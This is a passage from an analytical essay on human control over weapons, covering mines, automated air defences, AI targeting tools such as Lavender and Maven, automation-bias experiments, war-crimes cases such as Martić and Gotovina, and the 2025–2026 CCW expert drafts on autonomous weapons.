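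In 2025 five European states decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for. The five governments did not argue that a soldier who lays a mine controls who steps on it. Their departure shows that they were willing to accept the loss of control when they felt endangered.

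Bell's comparison with submarine warfare is less convincing. He cites Germany's unrestricted campaign in the First World War as a precedent for the absence of control, because submarines could hardly identify their targets and sank merchant ships without warning. More than 1,100 people died when a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915. But the U-boat's commander had watched a large passenger ship through his periscope before he gave the order to fire. He selected the target and triggered the attack, although his government had ordered the abandonment of restraint. Bell notes that the United States abandoned the same restraint against Japan in the Second World War.

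Someone can also be held responsible for the harm mines do. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from land mines, according to the Oxford Political Review. The commission did not accept that responsibility lapsed because the mines had kept working unsupervised. Root had thought it impossible to hold anyone responsible for drifting mines because nobody could trace them. Responsibility is easier to establish for a minefield in a known place, even if nobody selected the victims.

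### What would settle the point

One way to separate triggering from selecting is to imagine repeating the same release with different people and vehicles in the area. A trebuchet stone lands in the same place whoever is there. A pressure mine also explodes in the same place, but at a different time and under a different person. A homing torpedo may end up somewhere else, because it has turned towards one ship rather than another. An anti-tank mine falls in between, since a lorry sets off its fuse but a person on foot does not.

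| Weapon | What triggers it | Who or what selects the target | Can the user stop it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire ship | A fuse or clockwork | The crew | No |
| Venice balloon | A timer | The crew, but only the city as a whole | No |
| Japanese balloon | Pressure switches | The planners, but only a continent | No |
| Rains's road shell | A foot or hoof | Nobody, beyond the choice of road | Only if someone stays to disarm it |
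| Drifting sea mine | A hull | Nobody | Only if someone finds it |
| T5 torpedo | A hull | The commander, unless the microphones pick up a louder ship | No |
| Harpy | Reaching a radar | The seeker, within an area and a list that people chose | No |

We could determine who selected the target in a particular attack if we knew how many possible targets the weapon could have reached after release and whether a person had identified the one it struck. A crew that dropped a Fido on a lone submarine clearly selected the target, while operators who sent a Harpy over a region with unknown radars did not. For most modern weapons, launch orders, search limits and sensor logs could provide both facts.

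When weapons first began to select targets depends on the definition of selection. If a weapon selects only when its sensor distinguishes between possible targets, Rains's mines did not select anybody, and the acoustic torpedoes of 1943 are among the first clear cases. If it is enough that no person identified the victim, the practice is at least as old as the first buried shell. The CCW experts' description of autonomous weapons includes the ability to identify a target, which a pressure plate hardly has. The American directive on autonomy in weapons explicitly excludes mines, so it does not address the question.

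Under either definition, the mine-layer has less control than the catapult crew, unless he stays to watch the mine, as Rains proposed, and can disarm it when the wrong person approaches.

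## Does a person who approves a machine's advice control the attack?

A modern missile crew watches symbols that a computer has drawn and labelled. The person who approves a shot based on those symbols can choose the target, call off the attack and answer for it afterwards, and still be acting on a mistake that nobody in the room can detect. This arrangement is becoming normal. The legal scholar Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that many states treat teams of people and machines as the standard way to use AI in war.

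### Six seconds to deliberate

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that control over some weapons had become nominal well before modern AI. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined how crews had come to shoot down airliners and friendly aircraft. In their account, manufacturers gradually automated tasks through successive upgrades, and crews went from operating the weapons to supervising them. The crew's remaining job looks small but is very hard, because they have to notice the system's mistake and intervene before it fires. Five of the short-range systems, including Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it.

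Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in six seconds. They quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who wants "humans to deliberate about a target before initiating any and every attack". They also worry that states will come to accept less. At least 89 armed forces use air defences, and if nobody objects to a supervisor having only six seconds, that starts to look like an appropriate amount of control. Diplomats in Geneva could then agree on demanding treaty language that existing practice has already made meaningless. Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that the person understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, and be able to question what the system reports.

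The political theorist Elke Schwarz, quoted in Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that even when there is more time, people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. A person and a machine working together therefore usually settle on the machine's original answer. Suchman adds, in her work on algorithmic warfare, that a weapon can land exactly where its user aimed it and still kill the wrong person, because the intelligence behind the strike can be wrong.

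There is stronger evidence that control is poor in these systems than that it has declined. The catalogue lists what the machines can do but doesn't show how well crews performed before having them. On the night of 11 July 1943, American gunners on ships and ashore at Sicily aimed their own guns and shot down 23 of 144 transport aircraft carrying American paratroopers. They had more to do than a modern supervisor does, but they were no better at telling friend from enemy.

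### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis weapon system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used, and the *Vincennes* shot it down seven minutes later. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

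Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but could not tell what type it was, so the crew had to work that out:

1. An operator interrogated the aircraft's transponder and received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had left his equipment set to the range of the airport, so the reply may have come from another aircraft there.
2. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.
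3. The ship sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. The aircraft kept coming towards it at five or six miles a minute. Meanwhile the *Vincennes* was turning so hard at 30 knots that it heeled over.
4. Some 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was losing height, as it might in an attack. It was actually climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet (about 4,000 metres) when he gave the order.

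The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the report about its altitude. Bode and Watts suggest that someone may have looked up the airliner's old track number. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new number, and the old one had gone to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so the computer would have shown a plane descending.

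The nearby frigate USS *Sides* had no Aegis but received the same radar data over a link. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter. His specialists recognised its civilian transponder code almost as the *Vincennes* launched. People could therefore judge the aircraft correctly from that data, but the *Sides*, unlike the *Vincennes*, was not in a gunfight.

Crowe concluded that the captain had done what his country expected of him and that the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody faced discipline. Crowe's first public account had repeated some of the crew's errors. He had said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial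 Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports that blame fell on the operators rather than Aegis, and Heller cites the case as an example of people trusting a machine too little. That description is doubtful because nobody is known to have read the correct altitude and disbelieved it. The correct figure was on the ship but did not reach the man who needed it. Crowe recommended a display showing whether an aircraft was going up or down, which suggests he did not think the operators were the whole problem. The captain chose to fire, could have held back and was answerable for the result, but he was badly wrong about what he was firing at.

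### Two Patriots in 2003

The Patriot, an American anti-aircraft and anti-missile system, needs a person to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was designed to operate at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many other objects in the sky and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, had warned of this risk in a paper he wrote in 1992, after the first Gulf War had left the Army very pleased with the automatic mode.

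In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying them covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was thought to have. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's electronic identification and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision, and the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

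Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. When the interceptor switched on its seeker, there was no ballistic missile to find, and it hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

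In the Tornado case, a person approved the shot, though he had almost nothing to check the computer's label against. In the F-18 case, nobody decided to attack. An officer gave an order, the crews obeyed it, and it had an effect he had not foreseen. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army had taught them.

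These were two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that war. With so few cases, the underlying rate of such mistakes could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. But the Army considered the result unacceptable and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. The Army's general in charge of air defence had described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

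Hawley found that people are very poor at this kind of watching. Long periods in which the system works well make them complacent. They are slow to notice and understand anything odd, and they lose the skills they no longer practise. Automation therefore increases the training operators need, but the Army had cut both training and experience after the first Gulf War. Its courses emphasised rote drills, which left crews about as unable as the software to handle unfamiliar situations. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew is officially supervising it. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

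After the accidents, the Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and began teaching crews how to question a label. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley does not oppose automation, because he thinks a mass attack by ballistic missiles would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

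Switching off the automatic mode would not have solved every problem. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crew had heard warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to Iran, the operator tried to reach his superiors for permission, could not get through and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software was unlikely to have confused them.

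### Pilots who looked

People also make fatal mistakes when they can see the target. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq found two helicopters on radar. The pilots got no valid electronic identification, so they flew past to look. They mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks fitted with large external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds from some angles. All 26 people on board died, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff.

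The robotics professor Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, discusses the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots from the same aircraft did not know this. One inquiry counted 130 human errors. Time was short, but about eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots, far longer than six seconds. The pilots had come to look at possible enemies, and a quick pass by the helicopters did not change their minds.

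Reviewers can also miss errors when they have more time. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the coordinates, relying partly on faulty maps, and thought the building was a Yugoslav supply warehouse. Planners usually have days or weeks to prepare attacks on fixed targets, but the review that should have caught the error missed it.

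Relying on someone else's information to approve an attack is an old problem. The captain of the *Vincennes* relied on his crew, and whoever approved the embassy strike relied on the CIA. Information from a machine is often harder to test. A captain can ask a lookout what he saw and hear any doubt in his voice, then ask a second lookout, who may make different mistakes. A computer's label often comes without reasons, and every battery running the same software will tend to make the same mistake. A good display or a second sensor can make the label easier to check. The Crotale, a French system in Bode and Watts's catalogue, now has an infrared camera that lets the operator see whether a dot on the radar is a combat aircraft or a toy drone.

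### Real soldiers and imaginary ones

Heller draws on failures like these to extend his objection about idealised soldiers to the people who supervise weapons. In one series of experiments he describes, Patriot operators had to decide whether aircraft on their screens were friends or enemies. Some of the signs were misleading, and operators relied more on the misleading signs when they appeared early in the track, because they interpreted later signs in light of their first impression. Heller also cites research showing that over-trust in machines affects experts and teams as well as novices. Warning people about over-trust doesn't cure it and can lead them to ignore good information.

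Heller largely agrees with Bode and Watts about the facts, but they want states to prohibit weapons that people cannot supervise properly, while he wants to drop the requirement of supervision. He prefers what Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people would choose a lawful target in advance, without the pressure of combat, and show by testing that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers would. Cummings wrote in 2019 that computer vision was not nearly good enough for moving targets, but that armed forces would be obliged to use such weapons if they ever proved better than people.

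The Harvard National Security Journal, which published Heller's article, later published two replies. In one, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that Heller compares flawed soldiers with an ideal machine. His evidence for machine vision included a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects and a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither is much of a guide to performance on a smoky battlefield where people are trying to hide.

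Bo objects to comparing human errors with machine errors, because an error may come from both. People label the data from which the software learns and decide which patterns count as suspicious, and the software then influences what officers see and choose. She also notes that nobody has good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong, so there is no baseline against which to judge the machine.

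Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that he never claimed machines were already better. He argues that before using an autonomous weapon, a state must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers in that kind of combat. If no weapon ever meets that standard, he says, he will join the campaign for a ban. He considers it an empirical question whether software helps or hampers the officers who use it. In his view, deferring to a machine does harm only when the machine is wrong, and the problem when it is right is a person overruling it.

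This is a good argument about casualties, but it does not show that the person has control. An officer who approves a thousand correct recommendations without thinking has caused no wrongful deaths, but he would also have approved a recommendation to strike a school. His approval fails the tracking test because it does not respond to the facts. Heller can accept this because he values control only for its results, but someone who thinks that a person must decide whom to kill cannot accept it, even if the machine has a perfect record.

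### Lists of targets in Gaza and in Maven

The best-known evidence on how people approve machine recommendations comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Bo explains that such systems rely on assumptions about behaviour, for example that frequent changes of phone number suggest a combatant. One officer she quotes said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

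At twenty seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The magazine reported that the army had checked a sample and found the system right about nine times in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was male would remove hardly any of them, because a policeman or a man who shared a militant's nickname would also pass.

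The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, since hurried officers may skip an independent examination that the rules require. The army does not seem to have published how long the reviews took or how often officers rejected a name. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts of quick approvals were specific.

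Another Israeli system, the Gospel, proposes buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said that it produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the army had previously found 50 a year in Gaza. A team that had about a week for each target at the old rate would have about 14 minutes at the new one, even working day and night.

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. Schwarz and Renic cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that an operator using Maven could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, in a rapid "Accept, Accept, Accept", compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Signing off a target does not necessarily mean ordering a strike. Others may still have to approve the attack, but they will start from a target that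 somebody has already confirmed.

The report also found that soldiers in the unit recognised a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so only about 60 per cent of the time. A soldier who looked carefully could therefore have corrected many of the software's errors, though perhaps not while approving 80 targets an hour. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and the gap may well have closed.

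American commanders stress that people remain involved. In February 2024 US Central Command said that computer vision had helped it find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that a person checked every step that involved AI. Her statement answers the charge that the software acts alone, but leaves open what the person checks and with what evidence. The review requirement dropped from the Geneva draft in 2026 would have had the same gap, since a twenty-second check would still count as a kind of review.

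### Experiments on deference

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how easily a machine can change a person's decision about whether to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers playing a drone operator saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, which was in fact random, and they could change their minds. The researchers had told them beforehand that the robot could be wrong and had shown them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians.

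When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their own to not much better than chance. The volunteers were not soldiers, and they could not look at the picture again. With only a faint memory to rely on, they had some reason to consider the robot's advice. An officer who has 20 seconds and only the computer's file is in a similar position.

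*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Lauren Kahn and Scharre's co-author Horowitz, reports a larger experiment with less uniform results. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This gives more hope for training than the research Heller cites, though knowing about AI in general is different from knowing the weaknesses of one targeting system.

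### A test with planted errors

Counting how often officers reject a recommendation would not settle whether they control the attack. Suppose that software proposes 100 targets, of which ten are wrong, to three different reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Correct targets rejected | Wrong targets still approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 |
| Rejects ten at random | 1 of 10, on average | 9 of 90, on average | 9 |
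| Checks separate evidence | 8 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 2 |

The second and third reviewers reject similar numbers, ten and thirteen, but only the third one's decisions depend on whether the target is real. Airports test their security staff for this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Armed forces could plant false targets among the real ones in exercises, at the speed and volume of an actual campaign, and count how many the reviewers reject.

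If officers caught most of the planted errors, Bode and Watts's pessimism would be wrong for that system, even if each review took under a minute. The officers' approval would be a formality if they caught no more errors than chance would predict, however accurate the software was. The crew of a gun that fires six seconds after detecting a target would almost certainly fail this test for each shot. The crew's control would then lie in the earlier decision to switch the gun on and in knowing what might fly past.

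For past wars, the closest substitute would be logs of what reviewers saw, how long they looked, what they rejected and which strikes turned out to be mistakes. Where such logs exist, most are secret. Answering Heller's question also requires a comparison with officers who choose targets without software, some of whom would also do badly. The F-15 pilots of 1994 faced something close to a planted error when they encountered two friendly helicopters where they expected enemies. They flew past to look and still failed to recognize them as friendly.

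## How much control the law of war has required

An attacker can hit the wrong target without breaking the law of war. The F-15 pilots over Iraq misjudged what they saw, and courts usually judge people who make such mistakes by what they knew, what they could have found out and what they did about it. But Asaro argues that the law has also presupposed a human judgement behind each use of force, which is a more demanding requirement. If he is right, armies that fired without looking were breaking an unwritten rule. Otherwise, they may have met every legal requirement while knowing very little about whom they would hit.

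### The crossbow ban of 1139

Writers on arms control often begin with the Second Lateran Council, which in 1139 forbade crossbowmen and archers to practise their "murderous art" against Christians, on pain of anathema. The ban had little to do with control over weapons. It protected only Christians, although a bolt is just as hard to call back when shot at a Muslim, and it does not mention slings or catapults, which were less accurate.

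In a separate decree, the same council ordered that priests, monks, merchants and peasants should be safe at all times. That rule protects certain groups of people but doesn't mention any weapon. Historians disagree about the motive for the crossbow ban. Some connect it with shooting contests, since the council also condemned tournaments. Christian rulers kept hiring crossbowmen despite the ban.

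### Reasonable care before 1977

The 1907 Hague rules on land warfare came closer to addressing control over weapons. Before a bombardment, except in an assault, the commanding officer had to do all in his power to warn the authorities. During it, the attackers had to take the necessary steps to spare churches, hospitals and similar buildings "as far as possible". The same conference's treaty on sea mines mentioned control, but the bombardment rules required only an effort that depended on the circumstances.

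Lawyers still use a 1948 case as authority for judging commanders by the information they had. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops burn down most of the houses in Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg thought the destruction had probably been unnecessary, but it acquitted him on this charge because, given what he knew at the time, he could honestly have believed it was necessary.

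### Articles 51 and 57

Additional Protocol I of 1977 set out the duties in much more detail. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which it divides into three kinds:

- attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at one;
- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires.

The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol gives the V-2 as an example of the second kind. Poisoning a well would belong to the third, because the attacker chooses the well but cannot limit who drinks from it. An ordinary shell passes both tests if the crew can aim it accurately enough for the target and its surroundings, because its blast and fragments reach only a limited distance. Neither test requires that anyone be able to steer or stop the shell in flight.

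Article 57 requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians, to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as is feasible. Several governments declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges applied a similar idea to proportionality in the case of General Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

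The protocol's closest rule to ICRAC's condition about interruption requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a howitzer crew has orders to fire 20 shells at a crossroads, one every 20 seconds, and each shell takes 50 seconds to arrive. Just after the fifth shot, an observer reports a bus. Two or three shells are already in the air and will land. The duty applies to the fifteen shells not yet fired, and a crew that fires them after hearing the report breaks the law.

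The rule does not require anyone to be able to recall shells in the air, because it requires only the suspension of an attack, which may consist of many shots, and applies only once somebody learns what is wrong. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it added that the duty binds only those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. A rule that required recall would have outlawed the artillery of every government at the negotiations, and there is no sign that those governments intended this.

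The law does not require people to have a means of stopping a weapon or steering it away, but it may require them to use one if they have it. On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, with a bomb that a crew member steered using video from its nose. A passenger train came onto the bridge at the last moment, too late for him to react. He then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had moved and the bomb hit that too. At least ten people died. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor accepted that he could not have avoided hitting the train with the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the second strike had been reckless, and they recommended against an investigation.

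The law requires whatever precautions are feasible, so it also requires more as technology improves. The gunners at Cambrai in 1917 could not watch most of the places they shelled. A battery with a drone today may have to send it up before firing at a village, and could break the law by using the same howitzer the way earlier gunners did. Much of the harassing fire in Vietnam would be hard to defend under Article 57, though a road junction can itself be a lawful target.

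### The rockets fired at Zagreb

The tribunal applied the rule about weapons that cannot be aimed in its case against Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia. On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army attacked one of the areas his side held. On the next two days his forces fired rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. His lawyers pointed to military targets in and around the city, including the defence ministry and an airport.

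The rocket was the M-87 Orkan, which has no guidance. It burst 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and scattered 288 bomblets over about two hectares. The launchers stood roughly 50 kilometres away, the rocket's maximum range, where it could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. A circle with that radius covers about 314 hectares. If a rocket was equally likely to burst over any part of the circle, its bomblets had about a one in 160 chance of covering the building the crew had aimed at, and would otherwise land elsewhere in a crowded city.

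In June 2007 the trial judges found that the Orkan, given its characteristics and the range at which it was fired, was "incapable of hitting specific targets", so it made no difference whether there were military targets in Zagreb. They sentenced Martić to 35 years for this and other crimes, and the appeal judges upheld the sentence in 2008.

The judgment rests on the size of the rockets' error compared with the size of the target, and on who lived where the rockets could land. It does not rest on the crews' inability to see Zagreb or on the fact that nobody could have recalled the rockets. The judges also called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon" without qualification, which seems too broad, because firing the same rocket from much closer at an armoured column on an empty plain might well be lawful.

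The protocol does not apply to earlier wars, but its test can still be applied to their weapons. The Danish museum's trebuchet would easily pass if the target were a castle wall. The Paris Gun would fail for any target smaller than Paris, and a British bomber crew over the Ruhr in 1941 would fail if the target were a railway yard.

At the time, no treaty in force clearly covered such bombing. In 1923 a commission of jurists had drafted rules that barred aircraft from bombing a military objective when they could not do so without indiscriminately bombing civilians. The draft rule was similar to the one in Martić's case, but governments never adopted it.

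### Shells more than 200 metres from a target

Three months after the rockets hit Zagreb, Croatia retook most of the breakaway republic. On 4 and 5 August 1995, artillery under General Ante Gotovina shelled its capital, Knin, and three other towns. His defence said his gunners had aimed at military targets. Most of the impacts the judges could locate were near such targets, so the case depended on those farther away.

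In April 2011 the trial judges accepted that gunners had aimed at an identified military target if their shell landed within 200 metres of it. They generally took impacts further away as a sign that the gunners had fired at the town itself. By the defence's count, only about one shell in twenty fell outside the limit. The judges also relied on an order to put the towns "under artillery fire", and on the shelling, from about 25 kilometres away, of an apartment building where Martić lived. They concluded that the army had treated whole towns as targets, and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years.

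All five appeal judges agreed in November 2012 that the trial judges had not justified the 200-metre limit. No witness had proposed it. The trial judges had heard that wind, air temperature and shell speed affect accuracy, but said they lacked the evidence to assess these effects for each town. They then applied the same limit to guns and rocket launchers at different distances.

The scatter formula for a bell curve shows how much this matters. Suppose gunners fire 1,000 shells, all aimed at lawful targets:

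| Circular error probable | Shells expected to land more than 200 metres away |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | Practically none |
| 100 metres | About 63 |
| 150 metres | About 290 |

If half the shells normally land within 50 metres of the aim point, even a few landing more than 200 metres away suggest another target or a serious mistake. But if half normally land within 150 metres, even hundreds landing more than 200 metres away are not evidence of either.

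Without the 200-metre limit, three of the judges thought the remaining evidence was too weak, and they acquitted Gotovina. They reasoned that some of the distant shells might have been aimed at moving vehicles, and that the order did not have to mean shelling the towns indiscriminately. The other two judges, Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar, dissented strongly. Agius objected that the impacts still had to be considered even if the limit was wrong, and that some shells had landed much further away than 200 metres. His objection is fair, because the majority rejected the limit without saying what standard would have been better.

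For older weapons, the appeal means that the size of a miss does not by itself show that the crew lacked control or aimed at civilians. A court also needs to know how accurate that gun could be in that weather. An army with worn barrels can therefore explain away larger misses than an army with good ones, at least until its guns are so inaccurate that they fail the test applied to Martić's rockets. The duty to choose the least harmful feasible weapon reduces this advantage, but only if the army has a better one.

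The 200-metre dispute also shows a gap in how this body of law would apply to weapons that select their own targets. The judges used the distance between a shell's impact and a military target as evidence of what the gunners had meant to hit. When a self-targeting weapon mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, the point of impact is not evidence of anyone's intentions.

### The clauses drafted in Geneva

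The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the CCW, has spent three years drafting rules for these weapons. Its draft *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, holds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep their use and effects lawful. The draft lists measures by which states "should" ensure this, but none of them requires full awareness of the target area or time to deliberate about each strike.

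The measures apply only to autonomous weapons, but trying them on a howitzer and an old-fashioned anchored sea mine shows how strict they are:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Howitzer with ordinary shells | Anchored contact mine |
|---|---|---|
| "a responsible chain of command and control" | Yes | Yes, when the navy lays it |
| Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use" | Yes, if the crew knows the likely error and someone knows the area | The place and the blast, but not the ship |
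| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Yes | One explosion in one place, but at any time and against any ship |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | Yes | Yes |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation | The gun can stop, but not a shell in flight | Only if the navy has fitted one |
| "a defined perimeter" and military objects only | Yes, if the commander keeps to both | A perimeter while the chain holds, but a fishing boat can set it off |

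The howitzer meets the draft's criteria well, though with the same ambiguity about the projectile and the attack that affected ICRAC's list. The mine does badly on the criteria for time and type of target. The catapult objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to the draft, which distinguishes between an inaccurate weapon that people aim and one that anyone who comes along can set off.

Some governments had wanted stricter control. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the lawyer Masoud Zamani lists the abilities that states told the UN secretary-general in 2024 people must retain, including the ability to change a system's objectives and to interrupt or deactivate it. A shell in flight would fail both of these requirements. Zamani objects that some munitions cannot return once activated, although accountability for them is relatively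 easy to establish because a person activated them.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The final report, which the experts adopted on 4 September, is weaker than the June draft. In 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean journalist Oh Se-jin reports that the experts removed the limit on the number of engagements, the rule against a system changing its own mission without a person's approval, and a requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain what the weapon does.

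The most important deletion for the law of war removed a ban on using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL", or international humanitarian law. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, using the information available before an attack, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it. The United States said the clause duplicated another one. Austria replied that the clause reflected existing law and that no delegation had questioned it before.

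Israel is right that the law accepts mistakes by people who took reasonable care, as Rendulic's case shows. But an attacker must still judge what civilian harm to expect, and cannot do so for a weapon whose effects are unknown. If the words "as required by IHL" are given effect, the deleted clause required no more than this. The American and Israeli objections also conflict, since a clause that merely repeats the law cannot demand more than the law does. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the deletion, linked the clause directly to the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

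The experts also reversed the order of a phrase, so the text now calls for "control and human judgment". According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan feared that "control" could then mean control by a machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

The choice of when people exercise control matters more. One of the chair's questions listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* was whether people could exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". Italy later described the adopted text as recognising control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Recognising indirect control is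 close to the view that control lies in planning and command.

### Whether a howitzer or a mine is covered at all

The adopted text covers only systems that can identify and select a target. It therefore excludes an ordinary howitzer shell, which does neither, and probably excludes a contact mine. It is much more likely to cover a modern mine that compares a ship's sound with a stored list.

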